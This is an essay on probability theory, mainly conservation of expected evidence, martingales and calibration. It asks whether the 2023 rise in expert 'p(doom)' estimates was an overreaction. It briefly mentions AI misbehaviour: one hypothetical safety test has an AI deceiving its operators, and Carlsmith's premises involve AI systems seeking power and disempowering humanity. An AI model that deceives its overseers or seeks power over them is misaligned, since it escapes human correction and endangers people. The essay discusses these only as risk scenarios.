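# Conservation of Expected Evidence as a Test of the 2023 Rise in AI Risk Estimates

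## The 2023 rise and the question of overreaction

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the same months, a number of AI researchers, executives and commentators began to say publicly that advanced AI might wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad, and some gave a probability. These probabilities seemed to be rising. Critics called the alarm an overreaction. They may have been right, and there is an indirect way to check, because probability theory limits how a reasonable person can expect her own estimate to change. If people in general raised their estimates too far in 2023, their later estimates should tend to fall back.

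### Credences and p(doom)

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a *credence* and usually write it as a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an author who is sure of being alive, fairly confident of still being alive at the next conference, and less confident that the talk there will go well. Someone with a 10% credence in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. A credence describes a state of mind, so two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

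*p(doom)* is slang for a credence, which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had used the term since at least 2009. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control over society.

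These are different events, and a sensible person will give them different probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes them mainly by whether humanity can recover. It calls a risk catastrophic if it hits roughly a tenth of the world's population across a wide area but humanity can eventually recover, and existential if humanity never regains its potential. Extinction is existential on this definition, but so is a future in which everybody survives and AI systems permanently hold all the power (permanent disempowerment), or one in which a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove. An "extremely bad outcome" is broader still and could include recoverable disasters.

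Someone might consistently assign 3% to extinction, 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 20% to any extremely bad outcome. Each category includes the one before it, so its probability must be at least as high. A journalist could report any of the three figures as that person's p(doom). If the 3% appeared one year and the 20% the next, readers would think the person had become much more pessimistic, even though none of the estimates had changed.

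A similar problem affects comparisons between real people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts two estimates side by side. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Nobody can tell from these numbers which of them is more pessimistic, because Amodei's event includes many more outcomes. Comparisons also depend on the period each estimate covers, since a figure for the next ten years should be lower than one for the whole century, and on whether the speaker is assuming that human-level AI gets built.

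Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that people who give probabilities for AI risk are making a wild guess and reporting a gut feeling. A gut feeling can still rise or fall for good or bad reasons, but it probably isn't precise enough to distinguish 12% from 14%.

### November 2022 to November 2023

When ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed, he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he found "completely unexpected". He had believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When he wrote the essay later in 2023, his estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He took all winter and much of the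 spring to adjust to this, according to Time.

GPT-4 made the argument public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed early on, and the letter's page now lists 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed early, on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the institute he founded.

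At the start of May, Hinton left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. In an interview that Fortune quotes, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than humans.

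The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

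An early objection, RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, gathered comments from academics at the Australian university, including the argument that the extinction headline draws attention while the risks of technology fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged. This is a complaint about which harms get attention. A person could make it and still think that 5%, or even 15%, was an accurate estimate of the probability of extinction. The claim that people's estimates had risen too high needs separate evidence.

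The British government held its first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how officials, business leaders, researchers and civil society advocates discussed a possible international AI body similar to the UN's climate panel. By the end of the year, general newspapers were explaining p(doom) to their readers.

Neither open letter contains a probability. Someone could have signed the statement that extinction from AI deserves the same priority as nuclear war whether they put the probability at 1% or 50%. So the letters are good evidence that many prominent people were worried in the spring of 2023, but rather poor evidence of how much anyone's credence had changed.

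### What exactly went up?

"Estimates rose in 2023" could describe several different changes, which people often run together.

Individuals can raise their own estimates. Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds, but the earlier estimates they described were of when human-level or smarter-than-human AI would arrive. A nearer date is a reason to worry more about catastrophe by a given year, but it does not determine how much more. In July 2023 Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, but his essay, one of the most candid of these accounts, gives no figure from before ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell how much his estimate had changed.

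The average published estimate can rise because new people start to give figures, and they may be more worried than those who were already giving them. More people were certainly speaking publicly about AI risk in 2023. The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era", and named Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those who had taken it up. Suppose ten people have published estimates of 5% each. Five others have privately thought 20% for years, and in May 2023 they decide that it has become respectable to say so. The average published estimate rises from 5% to 10%, though nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers can also hide a real rise. If the original ten all moved up to 7% while ten newcomers gave estimates of 1%, the average would fall to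 4%.

Estimates can also appear to rise because newspapers print more of them. The clearest example is from September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views and millions of people learned that AI researchers debate the odds of human extinction. Axios pointed out that influential people in the field had been saying such things for years; Amodei's 25% estimate was already a year old. Anyone who tracked p(doom) by counting headlines would have recorded a large jump that week. Presumably some of the attention in 2023 also went to older estimates.

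Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's successive credences in one claim, not to the average over a changing group of people or to the number of headlines. Testing whether the 2023 rise was an overreaction in this sense therefore requires first finding people whose own estimates changed.

### From 2% to 15%

Suppose, then, an invented person with none of these complications. In October 2022 Nadia gives a credence of 2% to the claim that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In June 2023 she gives exactly the same claim 15%. There are three candidate explanations:

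- The news of those months warranted the whole move.
- She overreacted, and the news warranted a smaller move.
- She was correcting an old mistake, since 2% had been too low for what she already knew.

Expressed as odds, 2% is 2 to 98 and 15% is 15 to 85, so Nadia's odds rose by a factor of about 8.6. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, that increase is warranted if what she learned between October and June was about 8.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. If it was only 3 times as likely, she should have stopped at about 6%, and her 15% is an overreaction. But perhaps the arguments she had already read by October 2022 justified 12%. In that case, the new evidence only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 1.3 to justify 15%, and most of her increase corrects her earlier estimate.

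The arithmetic is easy, but we lack the inputs because nobody has a collection of past worlds in which to count how often something like GPT-4 came before a disaster. Bengio similarly says that we have no experience with machines more intelligent than ourselves, and so no statistics on what is safe.

Real cases also tend to mix the explanations. In the spring of 2023, Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, described how people grew more worried when they encountered a model like GPT-4. He thought this was reasonable for those who had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or experts to sign letters and quit their jobs over it. But a few years earlier he had published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070, and fairly soon afterwards he decided, on reflection, that it was too low. Bengio's case also has both elements. ChatGPT surprised him, which gave him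 new evidence. But he had also read a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, followed the argument, and carried on as before, which he now regards as short-sighted.

### Coherent and calibrated

We usually judge a forecast by waiting to see what happens, but this works badly for Nadia's claim, however long we wait. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score it. If humanity is fine in 2100, that outcome had a probability of 98% on her old figure and 85% on her new one, so it favours the old figure by a factor of only 0.98/0.85, or about 1.15. A person could be right to say 15% and see no catastrophe, just as a doctor can be right about a 15% risk to a patient who then recovers.

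Doctors and weather forecasters address this problem by making many forecasts. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines the standard they aim for. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, in the long run, about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance happen, and likewise for her other percentages. Checking this requires many claims with known outcomes, but p(doom) is an estimate for a single claim whose outcome is not yet known.

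*Coherent* means something weaker, and we can check it without waiting to see what happens. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the laws of probability as "coherence constraints" on degrees of belief. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain violates these constraints, whether or not it rains. So does someone who gives extinction a higher probability than "extinction or disempowerment". Coherence also applies to how a person expects to revise her beliefs. If Nadia says 2% today and is certain that she will say 15% by the summer, on grounds she trusts, something is wrong with the 2%, and she can see this without knowing anything about AI.

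A coherent person can still be badly mistaken about the world. Dawid proved that every coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. If two coherent forecasters judge the same long list of claims, and one assigns 1% to every claim while the other assigns 90%, both will expect to be well calibrated, but at most one of them can be.

Since the outcome is unavailable, we can only examine how Nadia's estimate changes in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Coherence requires only that she expect her future credence to equal, on average, her current one. To predict how her estimate will actually move, we must also assume that her expectations match the world, which is an assumption about calibration. If her estimate fell to 5% by 2026, that alone would show very little, because she may have had good news in the meantime. A fall among most of the people whose estimates jumped in 2023 would look more like a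 shared mistake, though they have all been reading the same news, which could also explain the fall.

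## What the rule requires of a sequence of estimates

Nadia, the invented forecaster, went from 2% to 15% on the claim (H) that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Within the next year she will learn whether a leading AI system fails an important safety test (E), say by deceiving the people who run it.

If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

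P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The conditional probability P(H|E) is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. By definition it is P(H and E) divided by P(E), so P(H and E) equals P(H|E) × P(E). The same goes for not-E, and the first line becomes

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

P(H) is Nadia's credence today. If she revises it by Bayes' rule, her credence next year will be P(H|E) after a failed test and P(H|not-E) after a passed one. The right-hand side is the average of these two credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and it must equal her credence today.

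Suppose she gives the failure a 25% chance and says it would move her to 30%. A pass must then move her to 10%, because her current 15% has to equal 25% × 30% plus 75% × 10%. The possible rise is 15 points and the possible fall only 5, but she thinks the fall is three times as likely. If she said that a failure would take her to 30% and a pass would leave her at 15%, her average later credence would be 18.75%, and she could not explain why her current estimate is still 15%.

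Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His opening example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, since witches try to seem virtuous. If a virtuous life were evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life would have to be evidence against it. People who worry about AI can make the same mistake. Carlsmith recalls overhearing one in 2018 who would accept observations as grounds for concern but only abstract arguments as grounds for comfort. If a failed test would worry Nadia more, a passed one must reassure her at least slightly.

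The rule also means that no one can plan an investigation and expect it, on average, to confirm what they already believe. Nadia can look for evidence that will test her 15% estimate, but if she expects that evidence to raise the estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

### From one revision to many

Probability textbooks call the same fact the *law of iterated expectations*, which says that today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation is today's expectation. It extends to any number of steps. Nadia's credence in 2023 equals the credence she expects, on average, to hold in 2024, in 2025 or in 2026. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It may rise or fall a great deal, but the amount the gambler expects, on average, to have after the next round is the amount she has now.

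A martingale's expected next value equals its present value *given everything that has happened so far*, including Nadia's own earlier estimates. In June 2023 she knows that she has just jumped from 2% to 15%. If she thinks that people who make such jumps come down again on average, for good reasons, and that she is no different from them, then to be coherent she should lower her estimate now.

The estimates must all concern the same claim. "By 2100" refers to the same event every year, but "within the next thirty years" covers a different period each time someone says it, so a sequence of those estimates need not be a martingale.

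### Reflection and its exceptions

Philosophers know a close relative of the rule as *Reflection*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write Cr₀ for someone's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at a later time. Then, for any claim A and any number r,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

So Nadia should now give A a credence of 30% on the supposition that she will give it 30% next year. In doing so, she treats her later self as an expert. If she does this for every value her later credence might take, her present credence equals her expected later credence, as Briggs (2009) points out in *Distorted Reflection*.

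Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose that in October 2022 Nadia is at 2% and is certain that she will be at 15% by the summer. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth $2 to her in October, so she is willing to sell one at that price. In the summer she is willing to buy it back for $15. She has lost $13 whatever happens to humanity, and she could see it coming. (Collecting on this ticket would be awkward, but the example only needs her to accept the prices.)

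He later decided that arguments like this were a poor foundation. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, instead uses a weather forecaster who says on the six o'clock news that there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. Anyone who reads his manual of procedures can work out that his eight o'clock update will be below 20%, whatever data come in overnight. We can see that something is wrong without betting against him. People deciding in the evening whether to take an umbrella want the best available guess at the morning forecast, and he isn't giving it to them.

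Van Fraassen draws a weaker principle from this case, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she might come to have. This suits people whose credences are vague, which is probably almost everybody with a p(doom). But the principle is very easy to satisfy. Anyone at 15% who can imagine ending up at either 1% or 50% satisfies it, however lopsided her expectations are, so a test for average drift needs the stronger principle.

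Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample to the stronger principle. In one, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten, so your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 10%, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. In another, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms, and knowing this gives you no reason to believe you can fly before you take it.

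Patrick Maher gives a less extreme example. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. He will be right if he knows, and right half the time if he is guessing. So your credence in heads today, supposing you will end up certain of heads, should be 95%. You therefore know now that you will later be overconfident by five points.

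Briggs handles these cases in two steps. Reflection holds without change for someone who is certain that she will revise by Bayes' rule and that what she learns will be true. Everyone else should use a corrected version:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. In Persi's case, D is 5 points. Averaging over the possible values of r shows that her expected later credence equals her present credence plus her expected bias. A person can therefore coherently expect her estimate to drift, provided she expects the drift to be a mistake. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying. She knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on board, and she is right not to raise it beforehand.

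She does not have to think she is flawless. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's imagined "Rational Joe", who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. Joe expects these errors to cancel, so his average D is zero and he expects no drift.

In the case most similar to 2023, which Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a groundbreaking discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence now, although many people feel she should wait for the contrary evidence, because nothing is wrong with her future judgement. She should not lower it if scientists merely get bored with their discoveries. Likewise, Nadia should calm down about AI today if she expects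 to calm down because she will have learned reassuring things. But if she expects to calm down because people get used to anything, her later self is the biased one, and she should stay at 15%.

Often a person won't know whether to expect her judgment to improve or get worse. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She expects to come out a theist. She might learn there to notice evidence she had been missing, or her standards might be ruined, or some of each might happen. Someone about to start work among people who are very worried about AI is in much the same position. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) therefore takes van Fraassen's principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of opinion in general. This leaves each person to judge whether a change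 she foresees is favourable.

### A predictable direction without a predictable average

People sometimes conclude from all this that a reasonable person should never be able to guess whether her estimate will go up or down. Carlsmith's essay of spring 2023 has a good counterexample. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her credence today should be

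80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

She knows she will probably become more worried, because an upward move is 80% likely. But that move is only 8 points, from 42% to 50%, while the downward move, which is 20% likely, is 32 points, from 42% to 10%. Each move multiplied by its probability is 6.4 points, so the expected change is zero.

Coherent people should often expect this kind of pattern. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, is also 99% sure that she is about to become more confident. A person who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect new evidence to lower her estimate a little at a time, with a small chance that it will raise it sharply.

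Comparing the number of people whose estimates rose with the number whose estimates fell is therefore a poor test. If a hundred people held the credences in Carlsmith's example and GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, all hundred would raise their estimates, and none would have reasoned badly. The sizes of the changes matter too, but the large decreases may belong to outcomes that did not happen, in which case measuring how the hundred people changed their estimates would not reveal them.

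### How likely is a large rise?

Although the direction can be predictable, there is a hard limit on how likely a large rise can be. Suppose Nadia's credence is p, and let x be the probability that at some later date it will be at least q, where q is higher than p. Credences can't be negative. So even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, her average later credence would be at least x × q. Since that average must equal p,

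x × q ≤ p, and so x ≤ p/q

A person whose estimate is 1% today should give at most a 10% chance that it will be 10% later. The chance can be that high only if she expects her later estimate to be either exactly 10% or exactly zero, and it must be lower under any more realistic expectation.

The limit also covers the chance that she will ever reach 10%, even if her estimate later falls. Suppose she freezes her estimate on the first day it reaches 10%. A frozen estimate has an expected change of zero, so the sequence is still a martingale, and its final value is 10% or more exactly when she has ever reached 10%. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

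The same limit also sets a minimum for what someone should believe now. A sceptic might put the risk at 1% but say she would raise her estimate to 20% if the case for AI catastrophe appeared in leading scientific journals. If she thinks there is a one in four chance of this happening within ten years, her estimate should already be at least 5%. Carlsmith makes a similar argument to people who say they will worry once the experts do, and asks how unlikely they had thought it was that the experts would worry.

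Nadia's estimate rose from 2% to 15%. In October 2022, she should have given such a rise a probability of at most 2/15, or about 13%. She could still be coherent, since events with a 13% probability are common, but similar jumps on one question after another would suggest that she isn't. Rounding also matters for estimates this low. Someone who says "about 1%" might have said 2% on another day, which alone would double the maximum probability the rule allows for reaching 10%.

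For falls, the limit applies to the probability that the catastrophe does *not* happen. A drop from p to q is a rise in that probability from 1 − p to 1 − q, so the chance of such a drop is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). For a drop from 15% to 5%, that is 85/95, or about 89%. Nadia could coherently hold 15% and think it nearly 90% likely that she will one day say 5%, if she expected otherwise to become nearly certain of catastrophe. So the limit tightly restricts rises from low estimates, such as those of 2023, but hardly restricts falls from the levels that people then reached.

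Together, the two versions imply that repeated swings should be rare. A rise from 20% to 30% is at most two-thirds likely, and a fall from 30% to 20% at most seven-eighths likely. The chance of going up and down like this ten times in a row is less than half a percent. Yet many people, including Carlsmith, report that their worry about AI varies from day to day. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part they are considering. If so, someone who publishes one figure might have given a different one on another day.

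### Her own expectations and the outside record

So far, the weights on Nadia's possible later credences have been her own probabilities. If she is coherent, her expected later credence is therefore 15%, whether or not 15% was a sensible estimate. On this *internal* reading, nobody can use the rule to detect an overreaction, because a coherent person who has overreacted doesn't think she has, and so doesn't expect her estimate to fall.

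Suppose that she has, and that what she had learned by June 2023 warranted only 6%. Omar, another invented forecaster, is at 6%. He agrees with Nadia that a failure on the safety test is 50% likely if H is true and about 21% likely if H is false, the figures her earlier answers imply. Because he gives H a lower probability, he puts the chance of a failure at about 22%, while she puts it at 25%. They both know that she will go to 30% after a failure and to 10% after a pass. On average, she expects to be at 15%, and he expects her to be at about 14.5%.

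So Nadia's estimate is nine points too high, and a year of news of this quality lowers it by half a point on average. If the news settled the question, she would end up at zero or 100%, and Omar would expect her final estimate to average 6%. How quickly an overreaction fades depends on how much people learn afterwards, and in a few years they may learn little about 2100.

Omar can't count on her estimate falling, either, since he thinks there is a 22% chance that it will double. In *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) give sufficient conditions under which an investigator cannot design an experiment that is certain to lower her probability for a hypothesis. They also discuss an example that extends this to an onlooker who shares her statistical model but has a different prior, which is roughly Omar's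 position.

The *external* reading concerns outcomes across many independent questions, and it requires calibration as well as coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to each of a thousand unrelated claims. If she is well calibrated, about 150 of them will turn out to be true. A year later she revises her estimates, raising some and lowering others. If she is still well calibrated on this set, the new estimates must average about 15%, because the share of claims that turn out to be true is the same. An average of 10% would mean that at least one of her two sets of estimates was miscalibrated.

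Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, so she is confident of passing this test. She may still fail it badly, and being coherent gives her no warning that failure is likely. Dawid called the implications of his theorem "destructive" for the theory of coherence.

The test of the 2023 rise relies on the external reading, but p(doom) is a single question. A thousand people's answers to it are not a thousand independent cases, because the same news moves them all. The question also has only one answer, and if H is false, the evidence will tend to push estimates down. Even if 15% was exactly the right estimate in 2023, someone who knew that H was false would expect the safety test to lower Nadia's estimate from 15% to 14.1% on average, and would expect enough further evidence to bring it close to zero. Someone who knew that H was true would expect the same test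 to raise it to 20%. Across a thousand questions, the upward movements on true claims and the downward movements on false ones would balance, but an observer of one question sees movement in only one of these directions on average.

### Drift that is no sign of error

Someone looking back from 2026 sees only the events that happened, and given those events, even a faultless estimate may have drifted predictably. A fair test has to subtract that drift before treating any remaining movement as a sign of overreaction.

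Katja Grace suggested a case in which your estimate of a risk will probably rise. You are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall about two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence in dying is therefore 80% × 10%, or 8%. After a mile you will probably see no sign, and your credence will rise to 10%, so you expect to become more worried about something that you also expect not to happen. In the other 20% of cases you will see the sign and your credence will fall to zero, which keeps the average at 8%.

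Some people hold views about AI with this structure. They think that human-level AI will probably arrive this century, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that nobody will be able to tell beforehand whether the risk is real. As long as AI keeps improving without a long stall, they should gradually become more worried. But their estimate can rise at most to its original value divided by the probability they gave to human-level AI arriving, so someone who thought this 80% likely can go from 8% to 10% and no further. Nadia's estimate grew by a factor of 7.5. Waterfall reasoning could account for all of that only if she had given human-level AI a 13% chance this century and then became certain of it. This reasoning also assumes that early AI systems provide no clues about how dangerous later ones will be. If they do, people's estimates should respond to those clues as well.

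In Grace's other example, the estimate rises and then falls. You plan to set off on a long drive at 3 pm, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. Suppose the drive carries a one in a thousand risk of an accident. In the morning, your credence in an accident today is 0.09%. It gradually rises to 0.1% by 3 pm, then falls with every safe mile.

Time that passes without a catastrophe matters for any estimate with a deadline. Suppose that in 2023 someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2053 and thinks the danger is the same each year. After three years without a catastrophe, 27 of the 30 years remain, and her estimate should be about 9.0%. For Nadia, whose deadline is 2100, the same reasoning lowers 15% to about 14.5%. Omar expected the same fall of about half a point from an overreaction of nine points, but here it comes from three years passing without a catastrophe.

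The decline would be faster if a person expected the danger to come early. If she thought half of her 10% fell within the first three years, she should be at about 5.3% by the end of them. If she thought all of it lay after 2035, three safe years would not by themselves change her estimate. We therefore need to know when a person expected the danger to work out how much decline to allow for in her estimates, and people who state a p(doom) seldom include this.

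In the 30-year example, the average credence for 2026, as calculated in 2023, is still 10%. There was about a 1% chance that the catastrophe would happen within three years and the right credence would rise to 100%, which offsets the decline in all the other cases. But nobody would be alive to publish a revised estimate after the catastrophe. This alone would make the estimates available for study in 2026 a little lower on average, even if people's credences in 2023 were perfect.

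Slow learning is harder to correct for. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) propose that professional forecasters make errors that look predictable because they are still learning how the economy works, which can take many decades. These forecasters read the news every day and know the relevant data precisely, yet their forecasts are biased, an error in one period tends to be followed by a similar one in the next, and their revisions help to predict their errors. Economists have traditionally taken these patterns to mean that the forecasters are irrational.

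To test the idea, they simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. These forecasters know that some shocks to interest rates fade and others last, but not how important the lasting ones are. They start in 1951 with fairly open-minded beliefs that lean towards stability, which was reasonable because American interest rates had been stable for most of the country's history under gold and silver standards. Rates then rose for decades and fell for decades. Quarterly movements carry little information about these long swings, so the simulated forecasters learned very slowly, and their forecasts showed all the main flaws of the real ones. A similar exercise for the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth gave the same result.

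The economists also ran simulations in which they set how long shocks to interest rates really last. Forecasters underreacted to news if they started out assuming that shocks fade sooner than they do, and overreacted if they assumed that shocks last longer. Those who started with the correct assumption did neither. After 70 years of data, the forecasters who had started with a wrong assumption were still a long way from the truth.

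All of these forecasters were coherent, but most would have failed an external test for drift. Similarly, someone who reasonably expected in 2020 that AI progress would level off might have raised her p(doom) each year that it did not. Someone who gave too much weight to rapid acceleration in 2023 might spend years lowering hers. Either path looks predictable in hindsight, but neither person could have predicted it, because she did not know which way her starting assumptions were wrong. A decline from the 2023 estimates would therefore show that they were too high, but not that people had reasoned badly from what they knew.

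The simulations show that ideal reasoners can produce such patterns, but not that real forecasters' errors arise this way. Farmer and his coauthors acknowledge other research in which individual forecasters overreact to news about several economic variables, though not interest rates. They also expect learning to be quick where a pattern keeps repeating, as with daily and yearly weather cycles, but AI catastrophe has no such repeating pattern. In their interest-rate simulations a decade is a "blink in the eye", and people who raised their p(doom) in the spring of 2023 have had about three and a half years to learn.

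## What later stability, rise or decay would each show

Suppose that Nadia, who went from 2% to 15% between October 2022 and June 2023, publishes a new figure for the same claim in 2026. If it is still about 15%, her friends may say that she got it right in 2023. If it is lower, they may say that she panicked, and if it is higher, that she was too slow to worry. Any of them could be right, but the new figure alone is poor evidence, because quite different explanations of the 2023 rise can lead to the same figure three years later. Four are worth comparing:

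- Fair updating: the news warranted the whole move, and she has weighed later news correctly.
- Overreaction: she moved further than the news warranted, but has weighed later news correctly.
- Late correction: 2% was already too low for what she knew in 2022, and ChatGPT made her notice. She may have corrected the whole error in 2023 or only part of it.
- Fading attention: AI was constantly on her mind in 2023. Since then she has thought about it less and worried less, though she has learned nothing reassuring.

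| Account | Later figure about the same | Later figure higher | Later figure lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair updating | Likely if little informative news arrives, since nothing else should move her. | Possible, after alarming news. From 15%, a rise is usually less likely than a fall, but larger. | Fairly likely if informative news arrives, because news usually reassures someone who thinks catastrophe improbable. Safe years also lower the figure a little. |
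| Overreaction | As likely as under fair updating if little news arrives, since the error does not wear off by itself. | Slightly less likely than under fair updating, because alarming news is a little rarer than she thinks. | Slightly more likely than under fair updating. Much more likely only if she goes back over her reasoning and finds the mistake. |
| Late correction | Likely if she corrected the whole error in 2023. | Likely if she corrected only part of it and keeps thinking, even without alarming news. | Unlikely without reassuring news. |
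| Fading attention | Unlikely, unless AI stays in the headlines. | Unlikely, unless some new event brings the worry back. | Very likely even without news, because she worries less when she thinks about AI less. |

Fading attention can follow any kind of rise, including one that was exactly right.

### How slowly an overreaction disappears

Omar, the forecaster at 6%, expected Nadia's nine-point overreaction to shrink by only half a point in a year. More informative evidence speeds this up only a little.

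Lena, another invented forecaster, says 20% when her evidence warrants only 12%. She is waiting to see whether a warning sign appears, which has a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.4 if not. If the sign appears, her odds should double from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33.3%. If it doesn't, they should be divided by three, to 1:12, or 7.7%.

Lena thinks the sign has a 48% chance of appearing (20% × 0.8 + 80% × 0.4), so her average later estimate, by her own reckoning, is 20%. Using the warranted 12%, the chance is only 44.8% (12% × 0.8 + 88% × 0.4), and her true average is

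44.8% × 33.3% + 55.2% × 7.7% = 19.2%

Her estimate is eight points too high, and this evidence lowers it by 0.8 of a point on average. Five independent signs of the same quality would lower it to 16.4% on average, which leaves more than half of the error. If no informative evidence arrives, her estimate stays at 20%.

Felix saw the same news as Lena but correctly said 12%. He will go to 21.4% if the sign appears and 4.3% if it doesn't. Their estimates rise and fall together because the evidence multiplies both their odds by the same factor. So an observer who sees Lena go from 20% to 7.7% can't conclude that 20% was too high, because someone for whom 20% was exactly right would have made the same change.

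The fall is weak evidence that Lena overreacted. The sign's absence had a probability of 55.2% if 12% was the right estimate and 52% if 20% was, a ratio of 1.06. If the observer had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right, he should now be 51.5% confident that she overreacted. If her estimate had instead risen to 33.3%, he should be 48.3% confident. More reassuring news would not be much stronger evidence, because even certainty that no catastrophe was coming would raise the ratio only to 0.88/0.80, or 1.1.

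This makes it hard to judge the 2023 rise by what happened to people's estimates afterwards. Reassuring news can explain a later fall even if the 2023 rise was not an overreaction. A further rise may likewise be a fair response to bad news. To call it continued underreaction, a critic would have to show that the estimate rose by more than the news can explain.

Stability is also weak evidence of good updating. Lena should not still be at 20% after checking for the sign, whatever she found. If several years bring a lot of informative news, an unchanged estimate suggests that the person isn't responding to it, or that the good and bad news cancelled out. If the years bring very little news, fair updating and overreaction both leave the estimate unchanged. Some people also repeat a number because they have said it before.

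A fall in a person's estimate would be more informative if it came without any relevant news. News could not then justify the fall, and we would have to ask whether she had found a mistake in her earlier reasoning or had just stopped worrying.

### Carlsmith's revision

The best documented case of late correction comes from before ChatGPT. In April 2021 Carlsmith released his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into six premises. The first is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans. Later premises are that some of these systems will seek power over humans and that this will end in the disempowerment of humanity. He gave each premise a rough credence and arrived at about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he raised his estimate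 to above 10%.

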